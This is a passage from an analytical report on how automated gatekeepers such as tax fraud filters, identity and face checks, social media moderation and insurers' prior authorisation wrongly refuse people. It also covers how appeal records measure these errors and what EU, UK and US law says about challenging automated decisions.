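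Decision files leave out people who never applied. Howson and colleagues found that a quarter of the South Africans in the survey who had never received the grant in its current form had not applied for it. They judged that about 70% of these non-applicants had been eligible. Some had no device to apply on, and others believed they qualified but expected SASSA to refuse them.

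## Operating records of fraud filters, identity checks and content moderation

Some institutions routinely publish counts of what their filters stop. Unlike audits, which usually follow a failure, these records cover ordinary years as well as bad ones.

### Tax refunds held for identity checks

A thief who has someone's Social Security number can file a false tax return and collect the refund. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used 76 filters to look for such returns in the 2025 filing season. It generally holds the refund on any return the filters select. If it can't confirm the taxpayer's identity from its own data, it asks the taxpayer to verify it online, by phone, in person or by post.

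The IRS's identity theft filters selected 4.4 million returns in 2024, about 2.4 million of them legitimate, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Legitimate returns made up 59% of selections on average from 2018 to 2022, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The 2.4 million were 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed in 2024. Because identity theft is rare, filters that select a small share of legitimate returns can still select more legitimate returns than fraudulent ones.

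By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 of that year's selections, leaving roughly 1.8 million returns in neither group. Thieves who never replied probably filed many of these, but honest people may have filed some, as with HMRC's unanswered letters. The 52% may therefore be too low.

The IRS noticed more fraud in a type of return that some of its filters excluded, so it changed the filters to include those returns (the type is redacted in the published audit). The filters selected 78,000 of these returns in 2023 and 263,000 in 2024, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. They therefore stopped about 71,000 more suspicious returns and 114,000 more legitimate ones. About 62% of the additional returns were legitimate, compared with 50% of the 2024 total. An agency that looks only at the overall share will underestimate how many honest people its next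 change will affect.

Holding a refund usually just delays it. Once taxpayers had verified their identity, the IRS processed their returns within 13 days on average, though TIGTA did not measure how long verification took. The IRS flagged about 2.1 million of the nearly 141 million returns it received in the 2025 season for possible identity theft, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent watchdog inside the agency. In 2026, more than a million taxpayers waited an average of 5.5 weeks for refunds, according to The Center Square's news coverage of the watchdog's next report.

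The filters also protect honest taxpayers. They stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds between January 2024 and November 2025. If a thief's return gets through, sorting out the real taxpayer's account takes about 18 months, so many people would probably accept a small risk of a few weeks' delay to avoid that.

### California's frozen unemployment claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department hired a contractor to score nearly 10 million unemployment claims for signs of fraud. The department stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants. At least 600,000 of those claims (55%) were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a brief from the state legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. These workers missed weeks of payments before they regained access, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) later told legislators.

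The 600,000 are people who proved their identity through ID.me, software that compares a photo or video of a person's face with their documents. The department tended to treat people who did not respond as fraudulent. But some had already used up their benefits and had no reason to log in, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents accepted.

ID.me also turned away an estimated 20% of the legitimate applicants who tried to verify their identity in its first two months, about 140,000 people, according to a state audit reported by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. If the same share failed after the freeze, the 600,000 who succeeded were among about 750,000 honest claimants who tried. This figure is rough because the software may have improved and some people may have succeeded later by another route.

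California's Employment Development Department told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards. The California State Auditor found in January 2021 that the department had no plan for unfreezing only the legitimate ones.

Manual checks had also worked badly. Staff examined about 40% of applications by hand, and a team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. By September 2020 the backlog had reached 1.7 million claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office credits ID.me with moving many claims out of the backlog and blocking people who used stolen identities.

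Fraud was also a real threat, and the state estimated that it might have reached $18.7 billion in a new federal programme for self-employed workers. The department normally checked claims against employers' payroll records, which self-employed people don't have, so its system had no good way to tell honest claimants from thieves. Fraudulent claims fell dramatically after the department stopped automatically backdating the first payment, which could be worth several thousand dollars. This change did not require the department to work out who was honest, but honest workers also lost the automatic back payment.

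### What a bank can count when it declines a payment

The IRS can estimate its false alarms because it asks the people it flags to verify their identity. A bank that declines a card payment in a shop may learn much less because its accounts, like the lender's, show only the bad cases it approved. An honest customer who is declined may use another card, or stop using the first one without telling the bank why.

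Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $L$ the bank's loss if it approves a fraudulent payment, and $C$ its cost if it declines an honest one. Declining is cheaper for the bank when:

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a bank loses £100 if it approves a fraudulent payment and a £1 fee if it declines an honest one. If it counts only those losses, it should decline any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud, even though 99 of every 100 payments at that threshold are honest. If it also counts a 3% chance that a declined customer will close an account worth £300 to the bank, the cost of declining an honest payment rises to £10 and the threshold to about 9%. Adding £50 of harm to a customer left without a train fare would raise the threshold to 37.5%.

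A bank that can't measure the customers it loses will therefore set its threshold too low, even if its fraud scores are accurate. It can partly correct this by texting customers to confirm doubtful payments. The replies also show how many of those payments were legitimate. People with unusual spending habits benefit most from these messages, because they can easily score above 1%.

### Faces that the software does not accept

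Face checks also depend on a threshold, but some people never receive a score. The software first has to find a face in the picture. It may then check the pose, eyes or expression before comparing the face with a stored photo.

In a survey of people with facial differences, described in Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community*, one respondent reported being unable to open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Another got prompts from passport photo booths to open both eyes, although swelling keeps one permanently more closed than the other. A third travelled mainly while their passport was new, because their face changed so much that they expected later matches to fail. Interface, a British website, cites a World Bank example in which a man with Down's syndrome was denied an identity card because the software did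 not recognise his face as a face.

The campaign group launched the survey in late 2024. Among respondents who had tried passport e-gates, 12% said the gates never worked for them and 27% said they always did. For banking and similar secure apps, the shares were 14% and 21%. The answers are self-reported, and people who had had problems were probably more likely to take part. The survey also had no comparison group, and e-gates sometimes reject people without facial differences too.

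A controlled test would have to count everyone who stood in front of the camera. Suppose 100 people with facial differences try an app. It finds no face for 14 of them and wrongly rejects four of the other 86. An error rate based on only the 86 completed comparisons would be under 5%, although the app failed 18% of the people who tried it.

The harm from a failed face check depends on whether the person has another way in. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise them can type a code, but one respondent was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office switched off the face check. In 2025, people with facial differences told WIRED that failed checks had kept them from using public services. *Failures in Face Recognition*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes these accounts and calls for backup systems that are easy to reach. Backups would help people whose faces nobody thought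 to include in testing, although thieves will also try any route that is easier than the face check.

### Where moderation software loses context

Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, spent nine years building her business's Instagram account. In June 2025 she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and Instagram permanently disabled the account, treating the video as child sexual exploitation. Archer appealed within minutes, but Instagram rejected the appeal. Meta, which owns Instagram, restored the account and apologised only after ABC News in Australia contacted it, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026).

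Platforms can check videos by hash matching, which looks for copies of images that people have already identified as illegal. The software reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, that changes little if somebody crops or compresses the image. If the codes have 256 bits, for example, the software might treat two images as the same when no more than 31 bits differ. A new family video should rarely match. But a hash describes only the image, so a news report that shows an extremist group's video can produce almost the same code as the group's own post.

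A classifier can flag a video that nobody has seen before. An adult, a child and some bare skin might raise the video's score. The software cannot detect that the adult is the child's mother unless something in its input indicates this.

A language model could use a caption such as "my daughter's first swimming lesson" if the platform supplies it with the video. But an abuser could write the same caption, so more context doesn't settle every case.

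Sometimes the software describes a post correctly and the decision is still wrong. *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a TikTok video that Illingworth posted on 15 September 2026 to warn about a trend in which people shared sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools. TikTok removed the video, then restored it a couple of hours after an appeal, by which time it had lost most of its audience. Illingworth points out that the video really was full of threats against schools, because that was its subject. Better image recognition might have helped Archer, but it would not have prevented this removal, because the system needed to distinguish making a threat from warning about one.

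### What removal and restoration counts measure

TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, more than 96% of them automatically, and restored 8.8 million, or 4.8%. In the UK it removed about 3.2 million and restored about 316,000, or 9.9%. Illingworth takes these figures from TikTok's own reports. The UK rate may be higher because TikTok makes more mistakes there, or because British users appeal more often.

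TikTok's report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to publish moderation data, gives the precision of its automated moderation as 0.97 for the first half of 2026. TikTok counts a decision as correct unless somebody successfully appeals against it. Users appealed about 5% of removals and visibility restrictions, and TikTok reversed 51% of those it reconsidered. These numbers are enough to produce nearly the same precision:

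$$1 - (0.05 \times 0.51) \approx 0.97$$

The calculation assumes that TikTok made no mistakes in the 95% of cases where nobody appealed. If 10% of those decisions were also wrong, precision would be about 0.88. The number of restored posts is therefore close to a lower bound on the number of mistakes. It can be slightly too high if a platform restores posts that broke its rules, but it leaves out everyone who missed the notice, gave up or lost an appeal they should have won.

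Meta uses a better method, checking a sample of removed posts whether or not anyone appealed. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta says it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together more than half a million a day.

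These averages can hide a poor record in one category. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of Facebook content for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose it removes 300 million posts for spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence with 70% precision. Overall precision would be 91%, even though three in ten removals for violence were mistakes. For this reason, Meta measures precision separately for each category when it estimates the number of mistakes.

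Sampling also depends on the people who check the sample. A reviewer who sees Illingworth's video without the caption or the news story behind it may make the same mistake as the software and record the removal as correct.

### Account bans in 2025 and 2026

A wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful removal, because the owner may lose years of photos, messages and customers. Meta can disable an account after one violation in the most serious categories, such as child exploitation. In the summer of 2025 it banned 600,000 accounts that it linked to predatory behaviour. Around that time, a children's gym in Santa Barbara lost its accounts, and its owner also lost an account for a pet dog. Appeals failed, and Meta restored the accounts after a television reporter intervened, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025).

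Human review didn't always help. In another 2025 case, the BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed and confirmed a man's Instagram ban. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong, according to the BBC report quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take on more decisions about accounts and more of the appeals. That month, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged the accounts of the English-teaching business she ran with her husband. The accounts had nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and said she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) takes this case from a New York Times investigation. In another case, Meta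 deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. Meta's spokesman said that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper raised.

In the best-known Canadian case, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog, on 24 September 2026. Five days later, The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reported that she had been able to reach only AI chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' summary of a CBC News interview, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but it gave her another chatbot, which told her she had reached her limit of support interactions.

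Ault found suspicious login attempts and suspects that somebody tried to hack her account. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was wrongful. Meta told her only that the account didn't follow its rules, which gave her nothing specific to dispute.

There are reasons to make account recovery difficult. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, so a chatbot that restored accounts more readily might also give them to thieves. Some bans are clearly right, too. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, upheld the ban of a user who had threatened a journalist with severe violence. But the same decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning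 Process* reports that many people had told the Board they could not appeal or had never received an explanation.

These stories show that Meta's appeals process sometimes failed people whom the company cleared as soon as a journalist asked, but the stories don't give a rate of wrongful bans.

### Whether newer models make fewer mistakes

Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By August 2025 it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But Meta had also stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that it was taking down much less overall. If 15 of every 100 removals were mistakes before, a 75% cut would leave about four. If one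 removal in ten were still wrong, Meta would now be making only about 38 removals for every 100 it made before, and most of the improvement would come from removing less.

Later figures are better evidence for the models. Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems in early 2026, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of June at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Mistakes had fallen from as much as 13% of Instagram removals to about 8% in nine months. On Facebook, Meta used language models to find nudity that it had been missing, and the estimated prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Overall precision didn't fall, so the company seems to have caught more without making a larger share of mistakes. Other changes during the same months may have contributed.

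Meta also told the New York Times that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. These gains are useful, but they are averages and may not hold for unusual cases.

Automated moderation has large benefits. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the company removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. In the last quarter of that year, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

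People could not do this work alone. If users produce 200 billion items a quarter, reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 1.4 million full-time reviewers. Meta's figures imply roughly 500 million removals a quarter. Checking only those would take about 10,000 people at thirty seconds each, although thirty seconds may be too short to notice missing context.

Bans are rarer still. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 600,000 accounts in the 2025 sweep would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people, which Meta could afford.

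## Appeal records and the law on challenging an automated decision

Most institutions review a refusal only if the person appeals. A successful appeal corrects one decision, and a record of many appeals provides some evidence of how often a gatekeeper is wrong.

### What an overturn rate can prove

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses 100,000 requests, 10% of the applicants appeal, and 80% of them win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the institution reverses, is 80%. That means 8,000 of the 10,000 appealed refusals were found to be wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 90,000, so the 80% rate can't be applied to all refusals. The total number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 8,000, if the unreviewed ones were all right, to 98,000, if they were all wrong.

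With $N$ refusals, an appeal rate $a$ and an overturn rate $w$, the number of wrongful refusals $W$ must satisfy:

$$a\,w\,N \;\le\; W \;\le\; \big(1 - a(1-w)\big)\,N$$

The range would be much narrower if the people who appealed were a random sample, but they choose to appeal. Someone who is sure she qualifies has more reason to appeal than someone who was trying his luck, so appeals may contain an unusually large share of wrongful refusals. But some people with good cases are too ill or busy to appeal, or don't know that they can. Two very different gatekeepers can therefore produce the same appeal record:

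| | Careful gatekeeper | Careless gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 40% | 8.9% |
| Correct refusals | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of correctly refused people who appeal | 2.5% | 20% |
| Appeals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful appeals | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Changes in the overturn rate are just as hard to interpret. If an agency shortened its appeal form, more people with weak cases might appeal, and the overturn rate would fall even if the first decisions were no better.

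The calculation also assumes that every appeal is decided correctly. South Africa's grant appeals repeated the same checks, so a failed appeal was weak evidence that the refusal was right. If appeals always fail for novel cases, the 2,000 upheld refusals may be wrong too, and the upper limit rises to 100,000.

Random sampling, which Meta uses for removed posts, can narrow the range. If staff found 60 mistakes in a sample of 400 of the 90,000 refusals that nobody appealed, they could estimate 13,500 mistakes in that group, give or take about 3,200. Adding the 8,000 successful appeals would give a total of roughly 21,500.

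### Appeals about medical care

Medicare Advantage plans are private US health plans that provide government-funded cover, mainly to people aged 65 and over. Doctors have to get the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before some expensive treatments. Insurers increasingly use AI to help review these requests, but the published figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff.

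Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, and 91,000 failed. By the formula above, between 9% and 98% of all the denials were wrong.

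Even the 9% is uncertain. As KFF points out, an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document. In that case the insurer may have followed its policy both times, though the patient still had to wait.

Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, suggest that the success rate of appeals depends heavily on who appeals. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Perhaps only people with strong cases appealed equipment denials. But a low appeal rate doesn't always go with a high success rate. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%).

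More recent figures cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six of them denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The fall in the reversal rate from 80.7% may only reflect the smaller group of insurers and the exclusion of urgent requests. Insurers now have to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

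The median first decision took about one day, a benefit of faster processing. Insurers don't have to publish how long appeals take. Federal rules generally allow a Medicare Advantage plan 30 days to decide a standard appeal about treatment the patient has not yet had, and 72 hours for an urgent one.

### Appeals about social media posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users appeal moderation decisions. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

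Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. The rate varied by type of dispute:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
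|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Somebody else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The last row shows why wrongful refusals alone are a poor measure of moderation. A platform could reduce them by removing less, but it would then leave up more of the threats and scams its rules forbid.

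Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default in 72% of its rulings because the platform had not supplied the content. Users won 88% of rulings including these defaults, but a default ruling provides no evidence about whether the platform was right. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* shows that the same problem affected reports in 2025 that the centre had reversed more than three-quarters of platforms' decisions.

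Users waited an average of 65 days for a ruling, and platforms don't have to follow it. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that they carried out. It also can't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Those are among the most serious grounds for a ban, and the instant bans described in the previous section often involved one or the other.

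### Recourse can mean fitting in with the model

An appeal asks the institution to change its answer. Recourse leaves the model alone and changes the person's data instead. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, developed a way to calculate the easiest change that would get someone approved. If $x$ is the person's current data, $A(x)$ is the set of changes they could make, and $f$ is the model, the method finds the action $a$ that solves:

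$$\min_{a \in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;\,x)\quad \text{subject to}\quad f(x+a) = \text{approve}$$

Suppose a lender requires 60 points. Everyone starts with 40, gains 5 for each year in their current job, and loses 6 for each credit card with unpaid debt. A woman with two years in her job and one such card has 44 points. She could pay off the card to reach 50, then stay in her job for two more years to reach 60.

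This advice is useful because she knows exactly what to do and doesn't have to persuade anybody. But it also gives her a reason to turn down a better-paid job if another company offers her one next year. The new job would make the loan easier to repay, but she would lose points because her years in the job would return to zero. If the lender gives every applicant the same advice, it unintentionally discourages a sensible choice.

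Some people can't do anything to get approved. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, describe a test for this. They start with the reachable set $R(x)$, which contains every version of a person's data that the person could bring about. The person has no recourse if:

$$f(x') = \text{refuse}\quad \text{for every } x' \in R(x)$$

In the lending example, suppose a past bankruptcy lowers a person's score by 30 points for life, and time in a job adds at most 25. A former bankrupt with no card debt can reach at most 40 + 25 − 30 = 35 points. The lender will always refuse, however carefully the person manages money. Kothari and colleagues found that models built on consumer finance data can produce fixed refusals of this kind. A lender can run the test before using a model, and needs only the model's answers.

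The test is less helpful for the boat dweller, who technically has recourse because she could move ashore or give a friend's address. For someone with an unusual case, recourse often means giving up or hiding what makes it unusual, while the council's form stays the same.

### Where a novel case drops out of an appeal

A challenge to a decision can address the form itself. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an ideal challenge in six steps. The person learns of a harmful decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to challenge it, and makes an argument. The operator's system may then justify the decision, and somebody decides who is right.

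The boat dweller could drop out before this process begins. If the web form won't submit without a valid type of home, the council has made no decision, so she has nothing to appeal. If she submits it and gets a refusal, the explanation might be that 39 other claims share her address, which is accurate but omits that the software treats a marina as one household. She might reasonably conclude that the council doesn't cover boats, and not appeal.

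If she does appeal, she needs somewhere to describe her boat, which a form listing only the same three types of home would not give her. The council might then reply with a justification, such as the need to stop several people in one household from claiming. Whoever decides the appeal must have the authority to treat a boat as a home.

The explanation for a decision is different from its justification. In an example from Diakopoulos, a bank explains that it refused a loan because the applicant's debts were too high compared with income. It justifies the limit by its policy of responsible lending. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the figures are wrong, or the justification by arguing that another principle matters more. Many appeal systems are built to correct wrong figures. The boat dweller's address is correct, so she has to argue that a rule against double claims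 was never meant to apply to forty separate homes.

Diakopoulos acknowledges that real disputes are messier and that operators may withhold information or delay. People do better in groups, which can share the cost and keep up the pressure, but boat dwellers may not know how many others there are.

### Whether one person's appeal helps the next

If the boat dweller wins her appeal, the council pays her, but its form still has no option for boats, so the next boat dweller will have to win the same argument. In the national version of the grant, officers rejected 600 claims from people who had entered "house" for a boat. If 10% appeal and 80% of those win, the agency pays 48 households. The next winter it refuses the same kinds of claim. The 1,500 households that gave up on the form get nothing in either year. An analyst who counted successful appeals would find 48 boats, fewer than the 1,000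 the agency requires before it adds a category.

An appeal helps later applicants if its result binds future decisions, or if somebody has a duty to look for patterns in the results and change the system. Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes under each platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. Its rulings contain no general comments on policy, but it has passed examples to EU officials for a report on wider risks. More simply, an agency could require whoever reverses a refusal to record whether the cause was a wrong fact, a missing document or a missing category. Even a few reversals caused by a missing category would then be enough to prompt a search for others.

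There is a reasonable argument for keeping some appeals separate from the rules. An officer might pay one sympathetic claimant without meaning to create an entitlement for thousands. If every successful appeal changed the software, officers might become less willing to make exceptions.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known legal limit on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions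 must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has made Article 22 harder to avoid. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. Because the agency only calculated the score and the bank made the formal decision, each could have denied making an automated decision. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

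*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how much different data would have changed the result. That would help her find recourse, but in a novel case the most important fact may be missing from the data, and varying the recorded facts would not reveal it.

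The European Commission has proposed moving away from the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions, according to *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

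Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of high-risk software systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't give them a right to a different outcome.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Council has since given final approval to changes in the AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's proposal for these changes did not amend Article 86, but it delayed the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like these. It is therefore uncertain whether people can rely on Article 86 yet.

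The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for drivers, couriers and others who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review and must get a written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. This is one of the few rules under which one person's challenge can protect others. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

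Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from February 2026. Institutions can now make most significant decisions automatically, although stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A council could therefore automate decisions on its heating grant more easily than before, but it would have to give the boat dweller a way to explain her situation.

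American law varies by state and by type of decision, but Medicare Advantage has a useful safeguard. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The patient doesn't have to file another appeal or prove that software made the decision. KFF reports that a federal inspector general has suggested this automatic review encourages insurers to look more carefully at first appeals. That may help explain why insurers reverse 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, where no such automatic review exists. But the safeguard doesn't help the large majority of patients, who never make a first appeal.

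### The Uber fine and the meaning of human involvement

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and failing to inform drivers properly about automated decisions. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints that a human rights group submitted on behalf of 171 French drivers.

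The fine doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough, because the Dutch regulator had no human review to assess. It found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its current policies include human review, Gore-Langton reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

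In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023 that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Under EU guidance, which the Dutch lawyer Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision is not solely automated if a person examines what the software produced and takes other factors into account before making the final decision.

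An officer who sees only a fraud score and clicks "refuse" would probably fail this test, while phoning the boat dweller would probably be enough to pass it. Awkwardly, the rights in Article 22 apply only to solely automated decisions, so if the officer listens carefully and still refuses, the boat dweller can't use them to contest the refusal. She has to rely on whatever appeal the grant scheme offers.

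### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Huq, an American legal scholar, questions the idea behind Article 22 in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible reasons for such a right and concludes that none justifies a general one: greater accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned decisions, and harmful effects on society. He points out that people make mistakes too, and that they play a part in machine decisions when they design the software. He thinks the real disagreement is about when people should be involved.

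Requiring a person to make the decision can do harm. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. After pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer dangerous pipes. The studies of bail judges and hiring managers also support Huq's view that algorithms can be more accurate than people on average.

Huq would keep machines out of morally charged decisions and decisions where no measurable outcome captures what matters. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality. Such a right would probably help more people than a symbolic human review, because fixing a model improves every decision it makes.

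A calibrated fraud score may not help someone whose case the institution has no category for. A score is calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.7, of which 700 are fraudulent and 300 are honest, including 40 from people who live on boats. The score is perfectly calibrated for these claims, even though every boat dweller among them is honest and the agency has no record of who lives on a boat.

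Huq's point about timing suggests a narrower right to a human decision, because a novel case needs someone who can act after the software has been designed. The right would be easier to justify if it applied only when a person offered a relevant fact that the software could not consider. Unlike the right to be an exception, which requires care before a harmful decision, it would apply only after a refusal. It would cost much less, but it would not help people who never object.

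### People who can avoid the software

Some people already get a human decision without any legal right to one. *Analog Privilege* (Lévesque, 2024) is named for this unearned ability to bypass AI and receive personal treatment from people. For example, software in the child welfare system may flag a poor family that uses publicly funded mental health care. A rich family that pays a private therapist for the same condition leaves no record for the software to find. On social media, governments and prominent users can avoid the cruder automated moderation applied to everyone else.

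The people who got their Meta accounts back after a journalist called the company had this privilege temporarily. Their cases may have been no stronger than those of people who had no journalist to help them. Lévesque accepts that human treatment has flaws and that some AI systems may reduce inequality. Avoiding software is an advantage only if the human alternative is better. The Dutch students whom officials judged by their cars, for example, might have preferred an automated decision.

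A right to human review would favour people who ask for it, as officials' discretion does, so it could reproduce the same inequality. Automatically sending some refusals to a reviewer would be fairer.

Institutions also officially exempt some people from their checks. KFF describes "gold card" programmes, in which insurers exempt doctors with a good record of approvals from prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare has a similar exemption for equipment suppliers with an approval rate of at least 90%. These exemptions save time and reward people who follow the rules. But a doctor who treats patients with rare conditions may get more refusals because the insurer's criteria fit those patients badly. That doctor could fail to qualify, so the patients with the most unusual needs would still face the check while more typical patients avoided it.

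## Surveys and interviews: how people change what they do

Audits and appeal records cover people who asked for something and were refused. A gatekeeper may also affect people it never refuses, if they expect a refusal and change what they say or don't ask at all. The claim that software narrows what people do depends on evidence of such changes, which comes mostly from surveys, interviews and experiments on job applicants.

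### Coded words and tailored CVs

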